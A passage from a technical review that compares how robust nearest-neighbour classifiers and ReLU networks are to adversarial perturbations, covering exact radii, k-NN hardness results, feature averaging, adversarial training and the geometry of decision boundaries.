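| All programs, with skipping | Exact | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| Programs for the ten nearest wrong-class points | Upper bound | 1.491 | 1.128 |
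| Program for the nearest wrong-class point | Upper bound | 1.530 | 1.142 |
| Attack on a smoothed version of 1-NN | Upper bound | 1.616 | 1.264 |
| Straight towards a nearby wrong-class point | Upper bound | 1.851 | 1.446 |
| Towards the mean of another class | Upper bound | 4.561 | 4.179 |

The lower bound is within 8 per cent of the exact radius on MNIST and within 5 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. A single bisector therefore accounts for most of the radius on these images, as in the cluster model. The straight-line attack overestimates the radius by 24 per cent on MNIST, and moving towards a class mean triples it. The exact method took 178 seconds for all 100 MNIST images, about as long as the attack on the smoothed version.

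The method also works for perturbations measured in ℓ∞ or ℓ1, with linear programs in place of quadratic ones. The comparison with a convolutional network uses this linear-programming version to compute the exact error rates for 1-NN under ℓ∞ attack.

### Why gradient-based attacks overstate the radius

The usual attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of a score because it shows which small change lowers the score fastest. A nearest-neighbour rule has no useful gradient to follow, because its prediction is constant within each Voronoi cell. The gradient is therefore zero inside the cell and undefined at the boundary, where the prediction jumps.

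An attacker can approximate the nearest-neighbour rule with a smooth function and follow that function's gradient. The resulting input may fool the real rule without being the closest input that does. In that case, reporting the distance to that input as the radius makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, measured how much an attack can overestimate the smallest perturbation that changes a 1-NN prediction. They used images of the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each. Their earlier attack picked a group of wrong-class training images and used gradient descent to bring the input within a fixed distance of all of them. To change a 1-NN prediction, the input only has to be closer to one wrong-class image than to every right-class image. The attack's mean perturbation was 3.43,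 compared with an exact value of 2.48, an overestimate of 39 per cent.

The improved attack updates the chosen images and the distance threshold as the input moves. It also includes nearby images of the correct class, which the input must move away from, and tries several starting points. These changes reduced the mean distance moved to 2.75, still 11 per cent longer than necessary. The attack took about five minutes, while the exact search from *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, which solves an optimisation problem for every region with a different label, took about 30 hours.

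Attacks can overestimate how far an input must move to change the prediction of either a neural network or a nearest-neighbour classifier. If the overestimate is larger for the nearest-neighbour classifier, measurement error will give it an apparent advantage in robustness. Computing the 1-NN radius exactly rules this out.

### More than one neighbour

The exact distance is much harder to calculate when k neighbours vote. With two labels, a 3-NN prediction flips when at least two of the three nearest training points have the wrong label. An attacker must choose which two wrong-class points to move the input towards and which right-class point may remain among the nearest three, and each choice gives a separate quadratic program. With n training points, the number of regions to consider grows roughly as nᵏ, and each region can have up to k(n − k) linear conditions.

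For any fixed k, an algorithm can find the smallest perturbation that changes a k-nearest-neighbour prediction under Euclidean distance in polynomial time, but the exponent in its running time grows with k. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that no algorithm can keep the exponent fixed for all k unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. If k is part of the problem's input, deciding whether a perturbation of a given length can change the prediction is NP-complete.

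Their proof translates a known hard problem, finding a clique of a given size q in a graph, into a nearest-neighbour problem. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another, and finding one is hard even if every node has the same number of links. They assign each node a point in space so that linked nodes are closer together than unlinked ones. They then construct a classifier with 2q − 1 neighbours, where q votes decide the label, for which a short enough perturbation exists exactly when the graph has a clique of size q. The proof covers the worst case, and typical data sets may be easier.

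Barceló and colleagues also found that the problem is NP-complete if the classifier uses ℓ1 distance to find its neighbours, partly because bisectors in ℓ1 are not flat. The conditions remain linear if the classifier still finds its neighbours by Euclidean distance and ℓ1 is used only to measure the perturbation.

Wang and colleagues found a lower bound for k-NN that takes about the same amount of computation for any k. For the wrong label to win a two-label vote, at least (k + 1)/2 wrong-class points must be among the nearest k, and each must be closer than all but (k − 1)/2 of the right-class points. So for each wrong-class point, they take the (k + 1)/2-th largest bisector distance instead of the largest. The lower bound is the (k + 1)/2-th smallest of these values over all wrong-class points. For an upper bound, they choose a promising group of wrong-class points and solve the corresponding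 program.

On images of the digits 0 and 8, the lower and upper bounds were 2.27 and 2.49 at k = 1, and 2.18 and 3.79 at k = 9. Wang and colleagues describe their bounds as reasonably tight, which fits the results at k = 1 much better than those at k = 9, where the upper bound is over 70 per cent larger than the lower one. The upper bound rises steadily with k while the lower bound falls slightly, so these figures do not show whether voting made the classifier more robust.

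In the cluster model voting does help. The symmetry argument used for 1-NN also works when the attacker must bring h = (k + 1)/2 points of a wrong-class cluster closer than r = n − (k − 1)/2 points of the input's own cluster. It gives a radius of

√(d / (2 + σ²/h + σ²/r)).

With ten training points per cluster, σ = 1 and d = 10,000, increasing k from 1 to 9 raises the calculated radius from about 57 to about 65. The noise in several wrong-class points partly averages out, which moves the boundary closer to the surface midway between the cluster centres, at a distance of 71.

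### Searching outwards from the input

*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos et al., 2021) proposed a search that explores the order-k Voronoi cells around an input in order of distance. Each cell contains all the inputs that share the same k nearest training points, so the k-NN prediction is constant within it. Crossing a face into the next cell replaces one of the k neighbours with another training point.

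The search, called GeoAdEx, starts in the cell that contains the input and lists that cell's faces with their distances from the input. It crosses the nearest face, adds the new cell's faces to the list, and repeats with the nearest remaining face that leads to an unvisited cell. When the next face leads to a cell with a different majority label, the distance to that face is the exact robust radius. If the search runs out of time first, the distance to the last face it took from the list is a lower bound on the radius.

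Finding all the faces is too slow on large data sets, so the practical version of GeoAdEx considers only a limited number of training points near each of the k current neighbours. It can therefore miss a face, so it no longer guarantees an exact answer or a lower bound. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this version with the attack of Sitawarin and Wagner and with the two approximate searches based on quadratic programs. GeoAdEx found the smallest mean perturbation on all seven data sets for k = 3 and k = 5, and on four of them for k = 7. Its average improvement over the best competitor fell from 11 per cent at k = 3 to 4 per cent at k = 7. In some cases it took about ten times as long as the next best attack.

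The improvement depended on how well the classes were separated. GeoAdEx reduced the mean perturbation at k = 3 from 0.193 to 0.145 on Covtype, where the classes are close together, but only from 0.155 to 0.151 on two classes of Fashion-MNIST. When classes mix, a small cell with the wrong label can lie very close to an input, and methods that try only a few promising groups of training points easily overlook it. Published radii for k-NN may therefore be considerably too large on poorly separated data, but are more trustworthy for well-separated clusters.

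Verification methods have developed alongside these attacks. *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation* (Ranzato, 2024) tracks ranges of possible feature values instead of single inputs. Its proofs of robustness are always valid, but because the ranges are approximate, the method can fail to certify a robust input. *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) removes this limitation by dividing the space into hypercubes and recording in a graph which training points can be closer than others. It reports higher certification rates than earlier methods on widely used data sets.

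## Why training does not find the largest margin in input space

Frei and colleagues proved that, in the cluster model, gradient flow produces networks whose predictions flip after an input change of order √(d/K), although other networks of the same kind keep the same predictions under changes of order √d. Training enlarges the parameter-space margin, which compares the network's scores with the length of its weight vector. This margin can be large even when the decision boundary passes close to the data.

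### The margin that training enlarges

Let θ list all the weights and constants of a two-layer ReLU network. Since every score grows as the square of ‖θ‖, the parameter-space margin is the smallest value of

yᵢ·N(xᵢ) / ‖θ‖²

over the training points xᵢ with labels yᵢ. Maximising it is equivalent to finding the shortest θ that gives every training point an output margin of at least 1.

The logistic loss contains no term for this margin, but reducing the loss tends to increase it. If two training points have output margins of 5 and 10, the loss at the first is about 150 times the loss at the second. Doubling θ raises the output margins to 20 and 40, and the ratio of the losses grows to nearly 500 million. As the weights grow, almost all the remaining loss comes from the points with the smallest output margins, so further training mainly raises the output margins of those points.

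Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved a theorem that formalizes this intuition, and Frei and colleagues start from it. The theorem covers gradient flow on the logistic loss for ReLU networks in which scaling θ by a factor multiplies every score by a fixed power of that factor. If the loss falls low enough to guarantee that every training point is classified correctly, the loss then approaches zero and θ grows without limit. The direction θ/‖θ‖ converges to a stationary point of the margin problem. Such a point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, but another network may have a larger parameter-space margin. Because the predictions depend only on the direction of θ, the theorem constrains the final decision boundary.

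For a linear classifier with no constant term, the corresponding margin equals the input margin, so training pushes the boundary away from the data. With a hidden layer, the two margins differ.

### How each unit comes to depend on many clusters

At a stationary point, the weights and constant of hidden unit j satisfy

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼ.

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if the unit is active on training point i, 0 if it is inactive, and can be anything in between exactly at the threshold. The multipliers λᵢ are never negative, and are positive only for training points whose output margin is exactly 1. Each unit's weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of training points that activate it, which can come from many clusters.

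The effect on robustness is easiest to see when every training point lies exactly at its cluster centre and the centres are orthogonal. Let q run over the K clusters, and let λ_q be the sum of the multipliers in cluster q. Consider the vector

z = η Σ_q y_q μ_q,

which adds up all the centres with their labels as signs, multiplied by a small number η. Its inner product with the weights of unit j is

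wⱼ·z = ηd·vⱼ Σ_q λ_q s_qⱼ.

Each label appears twice, so its sign cancels and no term in the last sum is negative. Subtracting z from an input with label +1 therefore never raises the value reaching a unit with positive vⱼ and never lowers the value reaching a unit with negative vⱼ. Both effects reduce the score, and every cluster that activates a unit strengthens them.

The score of an input at a centre μᵣ, by contrast, comes from a single cluster, because μᵣ is orthogonal to all the other centres. Frei and colleagues show that the clusters' contributions, each summed over the units, are all of the same order. The attack combines about K of these contributions, so η only has to be of order 1/K. The length of z, η√(Kd), is then of order √(d/K).

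The same conditions show why gradient flow does not reach the robust network that Frei and colleagues constructed. That network has one unit per cluster, with weights 4μ/d, where μ is the cluster's centre, and a constant of −2 that switches the unit off for inputs from other clusters. At a stationary point, the same coefficients determine both the weights and the constant, so a unit with weights 4μ/d must have a constant of 4/d (0.0004 at d = 10,000) instead of −2.

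### Testing the argument

The argument that training causes the fragility has four premises:

- The classes are well separated.
- Some network of the same kind is robust.
- Training leads towards a large parameter-space margin.
- A large parameter-space margin can go with a small input margin.

The cluster model assumes separation, and Frei and colleagues explicitly construct a robust network for it. For real data, whether separation holds and whether a robust network exists are empirical questions.

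The premise about training holds exactly only in the limit of infinite time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied how quickly the boundary approaches its limit when that limit is the most robust solution. They used a network with two hidden units and two training points with opposite labels, at −1 and 1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, which gives an input margin of 1. Gradient descent approaches this boundary, but for almost every choice of starting weights, the remaining distance after t steps shrinks only as 1/ln t.

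The slowness comes from the shrinking loss. Once each unit is active on only one of the training points, the boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights, so the boundary approaches 0 only as the denominator grows. Each step changes the weights in proportion to the loss, which falls exponentially as the weights grow, so the denominator grows only as ln t. If the numerator is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the formulas imply that the boundary comes within 0.1 of its best position after about 220,000 steps, and within 0.05 after nearly 5 billion. A theorem about the limit may therefore poorly describe a network after a realistic amount of training.

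The convergence result extends beyond two layers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves convergence to a stationary point for a wide class of deep networks, including those with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The proof assumes that the network is nearly homogeneous and that training has already separated the classes strongly. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies two optimisers that update the weights differently from gradient descent, and defines the parameter-space margin relative to a chosen norm of θ. Both results concern the parameter-space margin, and the proofs of fragility in the cluster model still apply only to two-layer networks.

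An example with 16 tight clusters in 10,000 dimensions shows how far the two margins can diverge. Each label has eight clusters, the cluster centres are orthogonal, and every training point lies at the centre of its cluster. The table gives calculated margins for three networks that label all the points correctly. Each network's weights are balanced between the layers to make θ as short as possible without changing the network's scores.

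| Network | Parameter-space margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per label, pointing towards the sum of that label's centres | 8.8 | 25 |
| One unit per cluster, without constants | 3.1 | 33 |
| One unit per cluster, with the constants of Frei and colleagues | 0.031 | 50 |

The network with the largest input margin has a parameter-space margin more than 280 times smaller than that of the network with one unit per label. Combining clusters in one unit keeps θ short, because the sum of eight orthogonal centres is only √8 times as long as one centre. The constants, however, make θ much longer. A constant of −2 is 50 times as large as the length of its weight vector, which is 0.04. On the same data, 1-NN has an input margin of 71.

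Pointing each unit at a single centre does not make a network robust if the units have no constants, because an attacker can slightly activate all eight units of the wrong label at once, and their outputs add up. The gap between the two margins also depends on the number of clusters. With one cluster per label, the network with one unit per label has an input margin of 71, the same as 1-NN.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022), which preceded the work on clusters, proved a similar result for training points that are themselves nearly orthogonal. Frei and colleagues point out that this result requires fewer training points than dimensions and shows fragility only at the training points. The cluster model allows larger training sets and extends the result to new inputs. Both proofs cover every stationary point, so they hold whichever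 stationary point training reaches.

### Feature averaging

The proofs for stationary points do not give the trained network's weights. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that a ReLU network trained from very small starting weights behaves like the network in the table that has one unit per label. Under this conjecture, the hidden units that matter point in only two directions, one towards the average centre of each label, however many hidden units the network has.

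Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a version of this conjecture for gradient descent with a finite number of steps. They used the cluster model with orthogonal centres and σ = 1, and trained only the first layer. The second layer gives half the units a fixed positive weight and the other half a fixed negative one. After training, each positive unit's weight vector is close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and each negative unit's is close to the same multiple of the sum of the negative centres. The constants stay small. The network labels nearly every new input correctly, but its robust accuracy is nearly zero for perturbations of order √(d/K).

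This answers the objection about infinite time, but only under demanding conditions. If K is the number of clusters, the dimension must be at least of order K¹⁰ and the training set at least of order K⁷. The starting weights and the step size must also be very small. For ten clusters, K¹⁰ is ten billion. Li and colleagues say they chose these conditions to simplify the calculations and weaker ones may suffice.

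Their experiments found averaging well outside this range. With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 training points and ten hidden units, each unit's weights made about the same angle with all five cluster centres of its label. They saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 after merging its ten classes into two groups of five. In that experiment, they kept most of the image network ResNet18 fixed, trained only two new layers on its output, and used the mean output for each original class as that class's centre. They had already trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, so its outputs probably formed clusters by class beforehand. The result is evidence that the last layers average features, but does not show that the earlier layers do too.

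Li and colleagues then trained a network to predict the cluster instead of the binary label. To get a binary prediction, they summed the predicted probabilities of the clusters with each label and compared the totals. They proved that gradient descent now points each unit at a single centre, and that the resulting binary classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, suppresses the small responses of units for other clusters, as the constants do in the network of Frei and colleagues.

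Finer labels do not guarantee robustness, because a fragile network can fit them too. Li and colleagues constructed one in which the unit for each cluster points towards that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres with the same binary label. It predicts the right cluster with nearly zero loss, but perturbations of order √(d/K) still flip its binary predictions. Finer labels improve robustness because gradient descent tends to learn separate directions when trained on them.

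In another experiment, ResNet18 networks trained from scratch with all ten labels had higher robust accuracy than those trained with two, even though both were tested on the same binary decision. The task was to separate odd from even MNIST digits, or the two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. This is some evidence that the effect occurs in deeper networks. But the attack follows gradients, so it may miss some successful perturbations. Ten labels also give the network more information about the images, so the experiment does not isolate feature averaging as the cause.

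### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal found that changing the activation function can prevent averaging without finer labels. They replaced the ReLU output of a hidden unit with

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

For p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length one, a larger p multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. This makes the unit's output much smaller when x is poorly aligned with w.

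When the starting weights are very small, the units first turn towards particular directions, and their weights grow only later. The directions depend on the activation function's exponent, p. With p = 1, all the centres that activate a unit pull on it equally, so a unit with a positive output weight turns towards the average of the positive centres. With p = 3, each pull is proportional to the square of the cosine. If a unit's cosines with two positive centres are 0.6 and 0.3, the nearer centre pulls four times as strongly, and the unit tends to turn towards it.

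Min and Vidal proved part of this account for training sets that contain only the cluster centres. When p = 1, a positive unit close to the average direction stays close to it. When p is at least 3, a unit that starts away from the average comes no closer to it during this first phase. In simulations with 2,000 hidden units and ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the units with large weights pointed towards the two averages when p = 1 and towards the ten separate centres when p = 3.

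The activation also makes a network more robust if it has learned the separate centres. When an attacker spreads a small change over m centres of the wrong label, the unit for each centre receives an input proportional to 1/√m. The total response of these units grows as √m with p = 1, does not depend on m with p = 2, and falls as 1/√m with p = 3, so the attacker gains nothing by targeting many centres when p is at least 2.

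For centres of length one, Min and Vidal derived critical perturbation lengths of 1/√K for the averaging network and √2/2 for the network with separate centres and p ≥ 2. For centres of length √d, the lengths are √(d/K) and √(d/2). The second length equals the radius of a nearest-neighbour rule that stores the cluster centres.

These lengths apply to networks constructed by hand, and the 2024 work only conjectured that training reaches them. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that gradient flow with the polynomial activation finds a classifier with the largest possible robustness on mixtures of round Gaussian clusters with orthogonal centres of length one, without adversarial examples in the training set. Gradient-based training therefore does not by itself make a network fragile, even on the kind of data where ReLU networks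 are fragile.

The evidence on images is more mixed. When Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden units to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, larger values of p improved robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and accuracy on unaltered images was slightly higher than with ReLU. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that robustness improved because the hidden outputs varied in more directions than those of the ReLU network. In a second test, they grouped the 256 classes of the Caltech256 photograph collection into ten artificial classes and used features from a network already trained on other photographs. Accuracy and robustness both rose with p. Very large values of p would make almost all the outputs and gradients vanish and stall training.

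### Training on perturbed and corrupted inputs

Adversarial training changes the objective by replacing the loss at each training input with the highest loss that any perturbation up to a stated size can produce. A boundary close to the data therefore raises the loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) analyses this method for two classes, each a single Gaussian cluster, centred at μ and −μ, with variance that differs by direction.

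If Σ is the covariance matrix, which records this variation, and perturbations can have any length up to r, the classifier with the lowest robust error is linear, with weights

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = r.

Here I is the identity matrix. Without perturbations, τ is zero and the weights are Σ⁻¹μ, which gives large weights to directions where the data vary little. Increasing τ reduces this emphasis, and when τ is very large, the weights point along μ, the direction from one class centre to the other.

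A calculated example with two coordinates shows the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Let μ = (1, 0.1), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. Without perturbations, the best weights are (1, 40), which rely almost entirely on the second coordinate. They misclassify 1.3 per cent of inputs, but the boundary is only 0.125 from the class centre, and perturbations of length 0.133 raise the error to 56 per cent. The best weights for perturbations of that length are about (0.91, 0.98). They move the boundary to 0.75 from the centre and reduce the error under attack to 18 per cent, but raise the error without perturbations to 13 per cent.

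Kumano studied whether a single linear transformer, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models, can learn this correction for many tasks. The model receives labelled examples of a new task in its input, and its weights stay fixed. With enough layers and adversarial training on many such tasks, its robust error on unseen tasks approaches the best possible, even though the examples it receives are unperturbed. Standard training cannot achieve this, even with unlimited data. The adversarially trained model can be less accurate on unperturbed inputs and needs more examples per task. Each class in these tasks has only one cluster, so the results do not show whether adversarial training prevents feature averaging when a class has many.

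Random corruption of the training inputs has a different effect. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced randomly chosen pixels in the training images with random noise but kept the labels correct. With 75 per cent of the pixels replaced, networks with three hidden layers still labelled 80 to 90 per cent of clean MNIST test images correctly. At about 90 per cent replacement, their accuracy was close to that of a centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

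A single image carries almost no information at this level of noise, but the noise partly cancels when a network combines many images. For very wide networks of any depth, trained on squared error, Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived the score for each class when p is close to 1. The part of the score that depends on the class, the signal, is proportional to the overlap between the test image and the class mean, after subtracting the mean of all the training images. The score also contains a random background. The signal grows in proportion to the number of training images and the background grows as the square root of that number, so four times as many images doubles the ratio of signal to background.

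Robustness here means accuracy despite corrupted training data. Whether a centroid classifier also resists adversarial perturbations depends on how the classes are made up. With one round cluster per class, its boundary lies midway between the clusters, the best position. With eight orthogonal clusters per class in 10,000 dimensions, the two class means are only 50 apart, and each cluster centre is 25 from the boundary, the same input margin as for the averaging network in the table. Heavy corruption would therefore produce a fragile classifier on such data, through a different mechanism than feature averaging.

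### Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold

Two other explanations for small margins start from the low intrinsic dimension of image data. Most of the input space contains no images, and training does little to constrain the decision boundary there.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) explains adversarial examples in linear classifiers by the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the centroid classifier. If the data vary little in some direction, the boundary can tilt far along it without misclassifying more of the data. Tilting brings the boundary close to the inputs, so a small change in that direction can move an input across it. The boundary tilts this way in the two-coordinate example above, where the angle is 83 degrees for the ordinary weights and 41 degrees for the adversarially robust ones.

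In their experiments with support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, the amount of tilting depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Strong regularisation moved the classifier towards the centroid rule. With weak regularisation, the classifier tilted to fit the training data more closely, and much smaller perturbations could fool it.

Tanay and Griffin also tested the claim that high dimension by itself makes linear classifiers fragile. They enlarged images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which increased the dimension about fiftyfold. The perturbation length at which the classifier misclassified 99 per cent of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the images, and the changes were just as visible. This supports the objection that a larger input raises both the score and the effect of a perturbation on it.

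In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel extend the geometric explanation to networks with curved boundaries. They treat natural images as points on a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Early in training, the decision boundary moves close to this surface almost everywhere. Training then bends the boundary slightly to one side of the surface or the other around groups of training images, forming shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side of the boundary.

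Shallow dimples are easier to form if the score changes steeply at right angles to the surface, because a small bend is then enough to label an image correctly. But the steep slope also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a small step off the surface. The step need not point towards images of another class, which would explain why many adversarial perturbations look like noise. Shamir and colleagues suggest that adversarial training deepens the dimples, and that the sharper bends this requires can reduce the classifier's accuracy. They observed both phases in small networks trained on data from a line in two dimensions and from a plane in three.

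The two accounts differ on how avoidable the problem is. In the linear case, severe tilting is a form of overfitting that regularisation can limit. In the dimpled model, the boundary stays close to the data because that makes the training set easier to fit, so any ordinarily trained network is likely to be fragile. The tilting analysis is mathematically precise but applies only to linear classifiers. The dimpled model describes how deep networks train, but it has no theorem that gives the depth of the dimples.

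Neither mechanism is needed to explain fragility in the cluster model. The perturbation that fools an averaging network points from one class mean towards the other, so it follows the differences between the classes rather than a direction in which the data vary little. When the classes are equal in size, the averaging network uses the same directions as the centroid classifier, which has no tilt by Tanay and Griffin's measure. The averaging network is fragile because it treats each class as a single group even though the class contains many clusters.

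The appearance of perturbations provides partial evidence for choosing between feature averaging and the dimpled model. For linear classifiers that separate the digits 3 and 7, Tanay and Griffin found that the perturbation resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, as feature averaging predicts. For GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies photographs, the perturbation is mostly fine detail with no recognisable shape, which fits the dimpled model better. But Li and colleagues conjecture that deep networks may combine features in more complex ways than averaging inputs. A perturbation that shifts such a combination could also look like noise in the pixels, so a noisy appearance does not rule out feature averaging in deep networks.

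## When the nearest-neighbour classifier is the less robust one

In the cluster model the centres are √(2d) apart, so the space between classes and the 1-NN radius both grow with the dimension. If the centres stay a fixed distance apart, the 1-NN radius shrinks as the dimension rises, and accuracy eventually falls to chance. 1-NN is also at a disadvantage when the data vary in more directions than the training set can cover, and when training labels conflict.

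### Clusters a fixed distance apart

Take two Gaussian clusters with opposite labels, whose centres are Δ apart, and one training point from each. With the typical distances between points, the bisector formula gives a 1-NN radius of

Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 2σ²d)).

The best boundary is the plane midway between the true centres, which are Δ apart, so a typical input is Δ/2 from it in any dimension. For Δ = 10 and σ = 1, that distance is 5, whereas the distance to the 1-NN boundary is 2.9 at d = 100 and 0.35 at d = 10,000.

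The 1-NN classifier is less robust here because its stored points are noisy. The vector between the two points has a component of length 10 along the line between the centres. Noise adds a component of about σ√(2d) in unrelated directions, which is 141 for σ = 1 and d = 10,000. The 1-NN boundary is therefore tilted about 86 degrees from the best one.

An input's distance from the boundary also fluctuates by about 1.2 around its mean, so in high dimensions many inputs fall on the wrong side. The table gives calculated values for Δ = 10 and σ = 1. Mislabelled inputs have negative distances in the mean. A classifier using the true centres would have accuracy and robust accuracy above 99.9 per cent in every row.

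| Dimension d | Mean distance to the 1-NN boundary | 1-NN accuracy | 1-NN robust accuracy at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 99% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 81% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 61% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.035 | 51% | 22% |

The robust accuracy stays above zero because about half the inputs fall on the correct side of the boundary by chance, and some of those are more than 1 away from it.

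When Δ is much smaller than σ√d, the radius is about Δ²/(2.8σ√d) and the accuracy is about Φ(Δ²/(3.5σ²√d)). Accuracy falls towards chance once Δ drops below the order of σd^(1/4), while the radius stays comparable to Δ/2, the radius for the true centres, only if Δ grows as fast as √d. When Δ grows at a rate between these two, 1-NN is accurate but much less robust than it could be. For example, at d = 10,000 and Δ = 40, it mislabels about six inputs in a million, but its radius is 5.4, compared with 20 for the true centres.

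With one training point per class, this comparison is unfair to 1-NN, because no method could work out the true centres from two noisy points. The linear classifier with the largest margin on those two points has the same boundary as 1-NN. The difference in method only shows with more data. Suppose a rule averages n training points from each class and assigns an input to the nearer average. Averaging divides the noise variance by n, so the radius becomes

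Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 2σ²d/n)).

At d = 10,000 and Δ = 10, this radius rises from 0.35 to 2.9 with 100 points per class, and to 4.95, almost the best possible, with 10,000. 1-NN uses little of the information in those points. With 10,000 points per class, its accuracy would still be only about 83 per cent, according to an extreme-value approximation, because which training point is nearest depends largely on noise.

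The same averaging made ReLU networks fragile in the cluster model, where each label had many clusters. Here each label has only one cluster, so a network that averages its training points computes nearly the right function. Which classifier is more robust therefore depends as much on the number of clusters per label as on the distance between clusters.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied data on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Points on the inner sphere (radius 1) have one label, and points on the outer sphere (radius 1.3) have the other. The best boundary is a sphere of radius 1.15, which leaves an input margin of 0.15 on both sides.

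A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere, so that the true label could not change, still found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

They then proved a bound that holds for any classifier. If it mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

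Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which identifies the error set that is farthest from the other points on average. That set is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Along any fixed direction, a random point on the unit sphere has a coordinate with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. A cap containing one per cent of the points must therefore start 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, which is only 0.10 in 500 dimensions. Most points are near the equator, so they are about 0.10 from the cap.

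The distance to the errors grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Doubling it to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from one per cent to about 1.6 in a million. An error rate of one in ten million would allow a distance of up to 0.23, somewhat more than the 0.18 measured for the ReLU network.

Gilmer and colleagues compared the bound with 60 trained networks of three designs, ranging from one hidden layer to eight. Wherever the error rate was large enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum the bound allows. On this data set, therefore, short perturbations do not by themselves show that training produced a poor boundary for the network's error rate, although the errors can still be attributed to training.

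The simplest network that Gilmer and colleagues trained shows how training can produce errors. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of 500 axes. The network is perfect only if every coefficient is between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 coefficients were outside this range, but the network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. A random point combines all 500 axes, so the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small largely cancel out. An attacker can instead move along the axes with bad coefficients. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect ellipsoid, further training reduced the average loss but created errors within 1,000 steps. With unlimited training data, the same network reached a perfect solution.

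#### The nearest neighbour is on the wrong sphere

1-NN does far worse than these networks. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are about r√2 apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes, because their directions are nearly perpendicular. Points on different spheres are about √(1 + 1.3²) apart. The typical distances are therefore:

| Input | To inner training points | To outer training points |
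|---|---|---|
| On the inner sphere | 1.41 | 1.64 |
| On the outer sphere | 1.64 | 1.84 |

An input on the outer sphere is closer to training points on the inner sphere than to those on its own, so 1-NN gives almost every input the inner label. About half its predictions are therefore wrong.

Moving the spheres farther apart does not help. If the outer radius is R, an outer input is typically √2·R from other outer points and √(1 + R²) from inner points, which is closer for every R above 1. With R = 1.3 and a million training points on each sphere, the nearest outer point would be about 1.63 away and the nearest inner one about 1.46. For the nearest training point to be an outer one, the training set must contain points in nearly the same direction as the input. The cosine of the angle between them must exceed (R + 1)/(2R), or 0.88 here, which would require more than 10^160 random points per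 sphere.

The distances contain enough information to separate the classes. The median distance to the inner training points is about 1.41 for inner inputs and 1.64 for outer ones, so a threshold between the two would classify nearly all inputs correctly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* uses the same concentration of distances to argue that its method gives a near-perfect classifier, even under attack, from a modest number of training points. 1-NN fails because it compares the distances to the two classes directly, and the inner training points are closer to inputs from both spheres.

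The round clusters in the cluster model are also thin shells, but they lie side by side. The outer sphere surrounds the other class, so a point on it is on average farther from points in its own class than from points in the other.

#### How much the spheres explain

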